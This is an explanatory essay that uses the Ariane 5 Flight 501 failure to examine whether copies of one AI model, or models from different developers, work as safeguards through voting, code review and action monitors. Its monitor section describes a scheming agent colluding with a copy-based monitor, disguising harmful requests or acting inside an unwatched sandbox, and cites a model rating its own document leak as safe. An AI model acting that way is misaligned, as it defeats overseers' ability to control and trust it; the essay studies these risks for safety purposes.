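Would a second program have saved the flight? Suppose that another team had written the backup's software from the same specification. The team would have received the old requirement to continue alignment after lift-off and the rule to shut down after any exception, but not Ariane 5's trajectory. The result would then have depended on details such as these:

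- If the team had stored BH in 32 bits, the backup would have survived. It could not have done so if the specification fixed the format at 16 bits. Garlington thought BH was a likely value to send to other equipment over a 16-bit databus, in which case both teams might have had to use the same format.
- If the team had protected the conversion, the backup would also have survived. A team that protected four of the seven variables at risk, as the original engineers did, but picked them at random would have included BH with a probability of 4/7, or 57 per cent. But a real team would have reasoned about which variables were safe, and on the information available BH looked safe.
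- If the team had found a way to align the unit that did not involve BH, there would have been nothing to overflow.

Separately written programs share fewer errors than copies do, so running a different program in one of the units would have made them less likely to fail together. Nobody can say how much less likely, because this error came largely from missing information that a second team would also have lacked.

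A backup unit from another manufacturer, with different sensors and its own specification, would have been more likely to keep working. The same is true of a backup limited to measuring the rocket's motion in flight. That limit would have excluded the alignment function, where the overflow occurred, even if nobody had foreseen the problem.

Leveson is sceptical of separately written versions, partly because the system that manages them can fail too. In a NASA study of an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control program, every software problem in flight tests came from the part that managed the redundancy.

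### What changed before Flight 502

ESA and CNES accepted all of the Board's recommendations, as ESA announced in September 1996. They turned them into a plan with more than 40 items. By mid-December, according to ESA's account of the preparations, engineers had written the following changes to the inertial unit's software and tested them on the unit alone:

- Alignment no longer ran in flight, and neither did any other function that the flight did not use.
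- Exceptions no longer shut down the processor.
- If the processor stopped anyway, the unit's outputs would stay at their last valid values.
- The software ignored underflows, which occur when a number is too small for its format.

The engineers also equipped the simulation facility to run tests with a real inertial unit's processor and with gyroscopes on a turntable. They planned to test the unit's electronics on the actual trajectories. The backup on-board computer would no longer switch off its processor after an anomaly. The company responsible for the rocket's overall design became the "software architect", with authority over the software inside each piece of equipment. This came close to what Le Lann wanted, since it made one organisation responsible for checking each part against the whole.

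ESA also reviewed what the rocket should do if both copies of a device failed. As a result, if a fault appeared while the main engine was starting, the countdown could stop automatically until 7 seconds after H0, half a second before the boosters ignite. The previous limit was 3 seconds before H0. ESA's *Ariane 502 launch campaign* (1997) mentions further work to let the rocket continue in degraded modes.

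After the loss, ESA chose to correct the inertial units' software and make it harder to stop, and it almost certainly kept the software identical in both units. ESA never said so outright, but it described a single set of changes, mentioned no separate program for the backup, and said that the rocket's overall architecture was not in question.

Flight 502 took off on 30 October 1997. The main engine shut down slightly early and the rocket reached a lower orbit than planned, according to FlightGlobal's *Success of Ariane 5 buoys Europe despite low orbit*. The most significant anomaly was an excessive twisting force that made the rocket roll, and ESA's *Ariane-502* (1998) discusses roughness inside the main engine's nozzle as a possible cause. Guidance did not fail as it had on Flight 501, but this is weak evidence that the new exception handling works, because alignment was switched off and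 the old overflow could no longer trigger it.

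## Several copies of one AI model as a safeguard

Two running instances of an AI model are copies if they have the same weights, even if they receive different instructions. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned, including errors. Training a large model is very expensive, but running another copy is cheap, so people who want a second opinion on a model's work often get it from another copy of that model.

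Copies of one AI model can serve as a safeguard in three main ways. Several copies can answer the same question, and the system uses the most common answer. One copy can review another's output. Or one copy can monitor another's actions and block the dangerous ones.

Most of the public examples come from software. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, writes changes to programs, and an automatic reviewer checks them. Both use the same underlying model, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program that normally wait for someone's approval) a day from outside OpenAI. In the equivalent service for Anthropic's agent Claude Code, several agents each look for a different class of problem, and a further step checks their findings against what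 the code does (Anthropic, *Code Review*).

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) measured how often AI reviews AI-written code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The study identified 2.8 million pull requests (proposed code changes) written by AI agents, mostly since early 2025, and found AI reviews on about 249,000 of them. The product that wrote the change also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product did so in 45,269, with some overlap. The study counted products, and one product can run on several models, so the number of reviews by copies of the model that wrote the change is unknown.

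### The four conditions for a joint failure

Four conditions together made both inertial units stop on Flight 501. Copies of an AI model fully meet only one of them.

| Condition | Inertial units on Flight 501 | Copies of one AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Same program | Yes | Yes, they have the same weights |
| Same input | Yes, in the respects that mattered | Often, but each copy can receive different instructions and information |
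| Same response every time | Yes | Not usually, because sampling makes answers vary |
| Response takes the unit out of service | Yes | No, a copy that gives a wrong answer keeps running |

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software then draws one at random using those probabilities, which is called sampling. Two copies given the same question can therefore start differently and reach different answers. But if their shared weights put nearly all the probability on one answer, the copies will almost always agree.

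The comparison with Ariane is also weak in two ways that the table leaves out. The standby inertial unit did the same job as the active one, whereas a copy that reviews a program does a different job from the copy that wrote it. The reviewer also has more time than the standby unit had; Anthropic's code reviews take 20 minutes on average. Gray's backups at Tandem worked partly because they could wait and try again, which the standby unit could not do.

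When the inertial units on Ariane shut down, they reported a failure. A copy of an AI model that gives a wrong answer keeps running, and the wrong answer looks much like a right one. The software behind the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter similarly ran normally while producing figures in the wrong units. If all the copies agree on something false, a voting system treats their agreement as a sign of success.

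### What a vote can remove

Suppose that a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70 per cent of the time on every one of them. Its mistakes are slips that vary from sample to sample. If five copies vote, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84$$

Now suppose another model is always right on 70 per cent of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Its average accuracy is the same, but all five copies agree on every question, so the vote is no more accurate than a single copy.

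Real models are likely to fall somewhere between these extremes. The last row of this table describes a model that finds some questions easy and is usually wrong on others:

| How often the model is right | One answer | Vote of 5 | Vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time on every question | 70% | 84% | 98% |
| Always on 70% of questions, never on the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% of the time on 60% of questions, 40% of the time on the rest | 70% | 72% | 66% |

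In the last case, a vote among a few copies helps a little, because it removes most of the slips on the easy questions. A vote among many copies lowers accuracy, because the wrong answer usually wins on the hard questions. The same happens in Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs. With enough copies, accuracy would fall to 60 per cent. Measuring only average accuracy would not distinguish these three models.

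Repetition can therefore remove an arithmetic slip that one sample makes and most others avoid, but not an error that the weights produce every time. If a model has learned the wrong date for a treaty, a hundred copies will give the same wrong date. Copies will also share a bad goal or a blind spot, such as a type of bug the model never notices. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, use this distinction to explain why voting has helped with reasoning but not with recalling facts. They concede that they cannot tell beforehand which kind of error a task will produce.

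Voting has a better chance when a question has many possible answers, because the wrong votes may scatter. If a model is right only 30 per cent of the time, the correct answer will still win when the wrong votes are spread evenly over ten alternatives, at 7 per cent each. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness* (2026) proves that agreement can be high and wrong only if the votes concentrate on one wrong answer. This seems to be common. On questions where the most common answer was wrong, that answer typically took between two thirds and three quarters of the wrong votes.

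### How much voting has helped

Voting over repeated answers became popular under the name self-consistency. An early success was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Google's PaLM-540B model scored 56.5 per cent with one answer per problem and 74.4 per cent with a vote over 40 answers, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The guide also states that accuracy keeps improving with more samples, but by smaller and smaller amounts. This holds for the first model in the table above but not for the last.

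Newer models make fewer errors for a vote to correct. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) combined up to 20 answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 models, using another model to pick the most consistent answer. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. On a set of mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 98 to 99.6 per cent with 15 answers.

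Loo considers this a poor return for 15 times the cost. For a safeguard, though, the remaining error rate matters more than the percentage points gained, and it fell by four-fifths, from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The test was small, so the difference amounts to only a few answers, but it suggests that even a very accurate model makes some mistakes that repetition can remove.

Results are less encouraging for agents, which take a series of actions before answering. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran agents built on four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions. Voting among three runs raised accuracy by 2.0 points for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.5 for GPT-5 and 0.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. Mehta's explanation is that an early wrong step commits an agent to a wrong answer, and agents often repeat that step in other runs. About 61 per cent of Claude's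 errors came on questions where it acted almost identically every time, compared with 25 per cent of Llama's. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the scoring rejected some correct answers worded differently from the official one.

Mehta got higher accuracy from the same three runs by giving an answer only when all three agreed. Three of the models were then right 87 or 88 per cent of the time, 6 to 14 percentage points better than a single run, but they answered only 54 to 62 per cent of the questions. Gemini gained only about one point. Part of the three models' gain comes from skipping hard questions, but it is still useful where a system can safely decline to answer, much as the Swedish signalling system could turn the lights red when its two programs disagreed.

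Varying the input as well would still leave some errors undetected. Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question is a text version of Ammann and Knight's data diversity, and unlike changing a sensor reading, it doesn't make the input less accurate. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports a test of twelve models on 1,700 questions, with the options in eight different orders. Each model gave the same wrong answer all eight times on between 12 and 27 per cent of the questions.

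Voting can also raise average accuracy while making a right answer less likely on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, gave two small models 198 graduate-level science questions and took 64 samples for each. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent for Llama-3-8B. Yet it lowered the chance of a right answer on 57 per cent of the questions for Qwen and 66 per cent for Llama. The averages still rose because large gains on a few questions outweighed small losses on most.

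Agreement among a model's samples was a poor guide to which answers to trust. On the questions where the samples agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5 per cent of the time for Qwen and 28.6 per cent for Llama. These are weak models, and the questions were far too hard for them. Current models would do much better on the same test, but some questions are too hard for any given model, and on those a large majority among its samples may be no more trustworthy than Qwen's.

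### A copy as a reviewer

The case for using copies is stronger when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but it is easy to confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633. A copy that would often fail to find the factors can reliably check them.

Trębacz and colleagues make the same argument about code. Writing a correct change may require a wide search, but one well-chosen test can show that a change is wrong. Their reviewer found a large share of the serious problems that people had already confirmed, using a small fraction of the computing effort that went into writing the code. Being able to run the code made it better at finding problems and less prone to false alarms. Running the code also makes the check more independent, because the result does not depend on the model's assumptions about the code.

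The figures from Trębacz and colleagues also weakly suggest shared blind spots. The reviewer's comments led to a correction 46 per cent of the time on changes written by Codex, compared with 53 per cent on changes written by people. The reviewer also found a larger share of the known problems in human-written code. They conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. The difference is small, and the two kinds of code may differ in other ways. But a bug that both the writer and the reviewer miss draws no comment, so the correction rates don't account for it. The list of known problems has a similar omission, because it came from comments by an earlier review model.

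A reviewer can be useful even if it misses some problems. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 per cent after Anthropic introduced its multi-agent reviewer. The company leaves the approval of pull requests to people.

#### Why the conversation matters

A model can review its work in the conversation where it produced it, or another copy can review it in a new conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference this makes. They had a model judge the same action presented in different ways. In the baseline, a user presented the action in a new conversation. In the other arrangements, the model judged the action in the same reply that contained it or in its next turn.

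One of their tests, which covered ten models in all, used real software problems. A model wrote a fix and rated its correctness on a ten-point scale, and the software's own tests showed whether the fix worked. Khullar and colleagues measured the ratings by the probability that a working fix scores higher than a faulty one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Where the model rated its own fix | Probability of ranking a working fix above a faulty one |
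|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 |
| Next turn of the same conversation | 0.92 |
| Same reply | 0.89 |

The model mainly rated its faulty fixes too favorably. In another test, it was five times more likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files. Some individual ratings reversed. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked the document itself.

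Telling the model "you wrote this" usually had an effect of less than half a point out of ten. The action's place in the conversation mattered more. Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently help.

Khullar and colleagues present this as a warning about self-monitoring, but it is also some of the best evidence in favour of copies. The model that ranked fixes correctly 99 per cent of the time had the same weights as the model that wrote them, so starting a new conversation was enough to remove most of the bias. The figure may be too high for work in general, because the software problems and their solutions are public and the models may have seen some of them in training. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* similarly recommends a subagent that has not seen the earlier discussion when unbiased analysis matters.

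A model also writes better tests when it starts fresh, without having seen the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that five models had written, choosing faults that were fairly hard to detect. When a model wrote tests after seeing the faulty code, the tests caught about 14 per cent of the faults, compared with 25 per cent when it worked only from the task description. The faulty code had evidently misled the model about what the program should do. But it cannot explain the three quarters of faults that the tests missed when the model had not seen the code. Some of those faults were hard to find, and others may come from a misreading of the task that the model repeats whenever it sees the description.

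Other evidence suggests that a new conversation makes less difference. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. The score combined the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a new session scored 28.6 per cent and a review in the original session scored 27.1 per cent, which was not a significant difference. A second review in the original session scored 21.7 per cent, worse than the review in a new session.

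A second fresh copy of the model found few errors that the first had missed. In *When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026), one fresh review found 56 of the 150 errors, and a second raised the total to 64. If the reviews had been independent, with similar individual scores, the second would have added around 20 errors rather than 8. Reports were matched to errors automatically, and the matching may have missed some reports in English because the errors were described in Korean. A bigger limitation is that the model had planted the errors on request rather than making them without noticing, so the test may understate how often copies share a blind spot.

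Several copies of a reviewer can also vote. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), which tested models on checking the steps of mathematical solutions, argues that voting helps when the reviewers' mistakes are random but entrenches systematic ones. On one measure, voting cut GPT-OSS 20B's score from 76 to 32 per cent. If these are plain accuracies, voting alone cannot explain the drop. A large vote loses only questions that the model gets right at most half the time, so a score of 76 could fall to about 52 at worst. The two set-ups must have differed in some other way. The argument is sound, but this figure exaggerates the harm from voting.

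### A copy as a monitor

A monitor has to judge an action before it happens. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little harm, and needs permission to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that gives or refuses this permission in place of the user. This agent runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the two agents are copies of one model only if Codex is running on that model too.

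In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed permission, and the monitor refused 7. In tests with invented dangers, it refused 90.3 per cent of the actions in which an overeager agent would have done harm, and 99.3 per cent of those in which hidden instructions had misled the agent. The main reason to expect a copy to do well as the monitor is that it only has to decide whether an action is safe, while the main agent has a task to finish and so is under pressure to treat a refusal as another obstacle.

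Anthropic's auto mode works in a similar way. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, noted from the documentation that the check seemed to run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when auto mode appeared in March 2026. Anthropic later compared auto mode with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for approval. The testers blocked 13.6 per cent of these commands and auto mode blocked 89 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The testers worked in an artificial environment and had less to lose than they would with their own code. But they also grew less careful during the session, while auto mode did not, and an automatic monitor would keep that advantage in real work.

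The published counts also show that the testers were more likely to miss a dangerous command if auto mode missed it too. They stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through (5 per cent), compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked. This is presumably because some dangerous commands look more harmless than others. Two copies of the same check would very likely share more errors than people and an automatic check did.

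A bad goal in the weights is harder to guard against than a mistake. If an agent were secretly pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, a copy monitoring it might share that goal and so have a reason to approve the agent's actions. Starting the monitor in a fresh conversation removes any leniency caused by the earlier conversation, but does not change the weights. The monitor's different instructions might keep the goal from affecting its decisions, but it would be unsafe to assume so.

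OpenAI does not offer Auto-review as protection against an agent that schemes in this way. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such an agent could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the monitor does not review its actions. Both problems would remain if the monitor were a different model or a person, but using a copy adds the risk that the monitor would help the agent.

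### Having only one chance

Some people who worry about advanced AI argue that its developers may have only one chance to get the safeguards right. While AI systems are weak or closely confined, people can recover from and correct their failures. Later, a system may become so capable, or gain so much access, that its first serious failure cannot be undone. The safeguards will have to work the first time under those conditions, although all the evidence for them will come from the earlier ones.

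Flight 501 shows how badly such evidence can mislead, since nothing in the inertial unit's clean record on Ariane 4 pointed to the overflow. A second unit did not double the evidence, because both ran the same software under the same conditions. Likewise, a good record across a million copies of an AI model would be weak evidence of how any copy would behave in conditions that none of them had met.

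Running many copies of a model helps find rare errors in conditions the model already encounters. At 100,000 reviews a day, an error that affects one review in a million will occur about every ten days. But someone still has to notice the error, because a wrong review doesn't stop the system the way the overflow stopped the inertial units.

Even a modest change in conditions can make a model a worse judge of code. When Khullar and colleagues had a model judge code that another model had written, it scored 0.99, even when the code was presented as its own earlier work. On code it had actually written, presented in the same ways, it scored between 0.89 and 0.92. Developers who tested a monitor only on a fixed set of examples would get the higher figure and expect it to hold in use. The Ariane engineers made a similar mistake when they replaced the real inertial units with software models in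 their flight simulations.

In both cases, a realistic test beforehand would have revealed the problem. This is an objection to the one-chance argument, because people who can rehearse the new conditions get more than one chance. It is uncertain how far they can do this with AI. Testing a monitor on its own model's work is fairly easy, but nobody has an equivalent of Ariane 5's planned trajectory for testing a system more capable than any that exists.

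Flight 501 is also a poor example of an irreversible failure. Engineers found and corrected the error, and Ariane 5 flew again less than 17 months later. The loss therefore gives no reason to think that a first serious AI failure would be irreversible or would come without smaller failures as warning.

Even with today's systems, some actions cannot be undone. A programmer can reverse a bad change to a program but cannot recall a confidential document once an agent has sent it to a stranger. That is why OpenAI and Anthropic direct their monitors mainly at actions that are hard to reverse. Before such an action, approval from several copies gives much less assurance than one might expect from their number, because an error in the weights they share can mislead all of them.

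## Whether different AI models make different mistakes

If copies of a model share errors because they share weights, a model with different weights should catch some errors that a copy would miss. One company's model could review code that another company's model wrote, much as N-version programming gives one specification to separate teams. Models from different developers do share fewer errors than identical copies would, but their errors are far from independent, and the most accurate models seem to share the largest proportion of their errors.

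### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the published multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so they looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the leaderboard with 71 models, the two models chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had nine wrong options, the two models matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices.

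The comparison with random choice exaggerates how alike the models are, because wrong options are rarely equally plausible. Exam writers include options based on common misunderstandings.

Agreement was only slightly higher when two models shared a developer, by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on the smaller. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on the larger one. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. Two models from different developers, Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

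Goel, Strüber and colleagues also found that mistakes grow more similar as models improve, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Their finding only partly confirms the earlier result, because both teams took data from the same leaderboard.

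Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine judges favoured models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 per cent on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama had scored 51 per cent. A likely reason is that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

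### The effective number of votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how useful a panel of different models is. Nine models from seven families (groups of related models from one developer) classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer.

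For each pair of models, Kohli calculated the correlation (φ) between their errors. It is 0 if the errors coincide only as often as chance predicts and 1 if each model is wrong exactly when the other is. The average across pairs was 0.391.

The effective number of votes is the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as the panel. Suppose that *n* models vote and that each one's errors have variance σ². The variance of their average is

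$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)\varphi\big)$$

For *m* independent voters it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\varphi}$$

For Kohli's panel, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, so the nine models carried about as much information as two independent ones. Copies with identical errors have a φ of 1, which makes the denominator equal to *n* and the result 1, however many copies vote.

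| Number of models | φ = 0 | φ = 0.391 | φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.68 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 2.18 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.52 | 1 |

At Kohli's average correlation, no number of models could carry more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, effective votes.

Choosing one model from each family did not help. Kohli picked the most accurate model in each of seven families, and together they had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel. The most accurate models tended to fail on the same sentences. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more correlated.

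More recent models show a stronger correlation. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. The three models were right 92 per cent of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, which leaves 1.4 effective votes. Three of Google's Gemini models had a correlation of 0.42 and 1.6 effective votes, so the models from three different companies were no more independent in this test than the three from one company.

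These correlations are easier to interpret as the chance that a second model catches an error. If two models are each wrong with probability *p*, both are wrong with probability

$$P_{\text{both}} = p^2 + \varphi\,p(1-p)$$

For the three models that Hossain and colleagues tested, *p* is about 0.08 and φ is 0.56, so a pair of them is wrong together about 4.8 per cent of the time. When one model is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for independent models and 100 per cent for copies with identical errors. A second model from another company would have caught roughly 40 per cent of the first one's errors, which is better than a copy but much worse than an independent model.

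A panel can have a higher effective number of votes than another and still be right less often. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six strong ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel's majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three models with only 1.4 effective votes. Weak models make different mistakes from strong ones partly because they make many more mistakes overall.

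A low correlation can also mislead. In another experiment, Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key so that a group of judges with the same bias failed together more often. The correlation fell, and the effective number of votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the panel's majority was wrong more often.

### Whether a panel beats its best member

Kohli repeated the test on three other sets of questions, and the best single model matched or beat the panel on all four sets. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues found the same with 15 models and 305 multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

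| Test | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set (Kohli) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set (Kohli) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (Kohli) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better answer (Kohli) | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law (Manrique and colleagues) | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

On the first set, Kohli calculated that nine independent models with the same individual error patterns would have scored about 94 per cent. Giving more weight to the more accurate models raised the panel's score only from 72.0 to 72.2 per cent.

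On questions about Colombian law, the majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was about 10 percentage points better than the average one, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. The vote would have been a good choice for someone who did not know which model was best. Finding the best model requires questions with known answers, and a developer may not have these for the errors that matter most.

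They also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, and infer that the models collectively knew the answers. But each question had four options, so if 15 people guessed at random, at least one would be right 98.7 per cent of the time. The figure is therefore almost no evidence of what the models knew.

Unanimous answers are more reliable than split ones, though less reliable than they appear. All nine of Kohli's models agreed on 319 of the first 1,000 sentence pairs, and they were right on 90.9 per cent of those. Where at least one model disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1 per cent of the time, so a system could use disagreement as a reason to ask a person. But if the nine models had made errors independently, their unanimous answers would have been wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time, rather than 9.1 per cent.

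### Choosing models that fail differently

If some models share fewer mistakes than others, a developer could look for those. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) started with the most accurate model and repeatedly added the one that contributed the most new information about the right answer. On yes-or-no questions made from medical exams, a panel of five models chosen this way was wrong 16.3 per cent of the time, compared with 17.0 per cent for a panel of the five most accurate models. The best single model was wrong about 16.9 per cent of the time, so even the better panel was only slightly more accurate than one model.

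Turkmen and colleagues also proved that adding models cannot remove all the errors if every pair is equally correlated. In their mathematical model, each AI model has a hidden score on each question and gives a wrong answer when the score falls below a threshold. If each is wrong with probability *p* and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, the error rate of an unlimited number of models approaches

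$$P_{\text{floor}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. On the medical questions, ρ averaged 0.55. If each model were wrong 20 per cent of the time, no panel with that correlation could have an error rate below about 13 per cent, however it combined the answers. With ρ = 1, the lowest possible error rate is 20 per cent, the same as for one model.

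This way of choosing models needs questions with known answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to avoid that requirement. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the text files, separately and in pairs. Two files that compress much better together than apart must contain similar patterns. They repeated the comparison with the characters shuffled, in order to remove similarities due only to length or character frequency.

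Models whose text differed more by this measure shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Under majority voting, panels of five models chosen for this kind of difference gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from other equally capable panels. Choosing panels this way takes some computing but no labelled data. Tieman and Markou think the effect is modest partly because today's models differ little from one another.

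Simply pairing models from different families may achieve even less. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 models judge whether claims were true and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. They read most of the judgments from the models' internal activity using probes, which are simple classifiers trained for the purpose. With one type of probe, choosing the second model from another family lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, shared acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

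The formula for *P*<sub>both</sub> shows why the gain is so small. Suppose each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but improving both models, so that each accepts only 15 per cent, reduces it to 6.8 per cent. A developer who chooses a less accurate reviewer for variety can easily increase the share of false claims that both models accept.

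### Detecting an error that two models share

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave each model pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both share an error.

Counting these contradictions gives a minimum for shared error. On three of the test sets, 8 to 37 per cent of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false, and the contradictions alone established a minimum of 2 to 11 per cent. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Those errors may be more worrying, because a model that has learned to be consistent will rarely contradict itself.

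Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to pick out false claims among those both models accepted. On familiar kinds of claim, it ranked a false claim above a true one 82 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. On datasets it had not seen, this fell to 64–66 per cent. Using the internal activity of both models worked no better than using one model's. A probe trained simply to recognise true statements did better than the detector, at 90 per cent on familiar claims. The best way to find shared errors was therefore a more accurate check, rather than a comparison of the two models.

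### Why different models make the same mistakes

The most natural explanation for different models making similar mistakes is that developers train them on much of the same public text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four models from competing developers, in 12,000 answers about writing systems, departed from the facts in nearly the same way, with an average correlation of 0.94, and attributes this to shared training material. That is plausible for facts that the public record distorts, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of shared text from the effect of similar training methods.

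There is little evidence on how training methods affect whether models make different mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and that a different architecture, Mamba, might not be enough to make models' mistakes differ. Hossain and colleagues gave three small models extra training on preferences, and their errors became slightly less correlated. The training used only about 200 examples, so the result is weak evidence about the much longer training that developers do. To settle the question, someone would have to train otherwise similar models on different data, or with different methods, and compare their errors.

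However, models can make correlated errors without a shared cause in their training. Eckhardt and Lee showed that separately written programs do so whenever some inputs are harder than others. Kohli tried to allow for this by grouping the sentence pairs by how much people disagreed about them. This explained about 7 to 34 per cent of the panel's shortfall, depending on the dataset and the number of groups. But a pair that people find easy may be hard for every model, so difficulty could explain more of the shortfall than this.

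Wrong answer keys are a more serious problem for the highest correlations. Suppose that two models are each truly wrong on 4 per cent of two-option questions, independently of each other, and that the key is wrong on 4 per cent. Where the key is wrong, both models are usually right and both are marked wrong. Their apparent errors then have a correlation of about 0.46 and coincide over six times as often as they would if they were independent. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.56 and a ratio of 7.7 for their three strongest models, so mislabelled questions could account for much of the result. They found that reversing up to 10 per cent of the labels changed little, but they tested this on models that were right only about 63 per cent of the time, for which a few bad labels matter far less.

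Bad labels cannot explain all the errors that the models share. When Kohli kept only the 179 sentence pairs on which at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine models still had only 2.7 effective votes. The programs that different AI models wrote from one specification also shared a plain mistake about circles, which did not involve an answer key.

The right remedy for a shared mistake depends on its cause. Two of the ten hardest questions on Colombian law concerned a document that none of the models had received, and another depended on a court ruling too recent for their training. Adding a second developer's model would not have helped with these questions, just as a second team of programmers would still have lacked Ariane 5's trajectory. Giving the models the document would have helped with the first two.

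### What the tests leave out

Nearly all these results come from tests with a few fixed options, whereas a dangerous failure might be a subtle flaw in a long program or a harmful action that looks routine. The test format can also create patterns in the errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, compared 24 models and found that the largest pattern, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, mostly due to one very small model. Kohli's models, however, answered the sentence questions in words rather than letters, and reversing the order of the options hardly changed the result.

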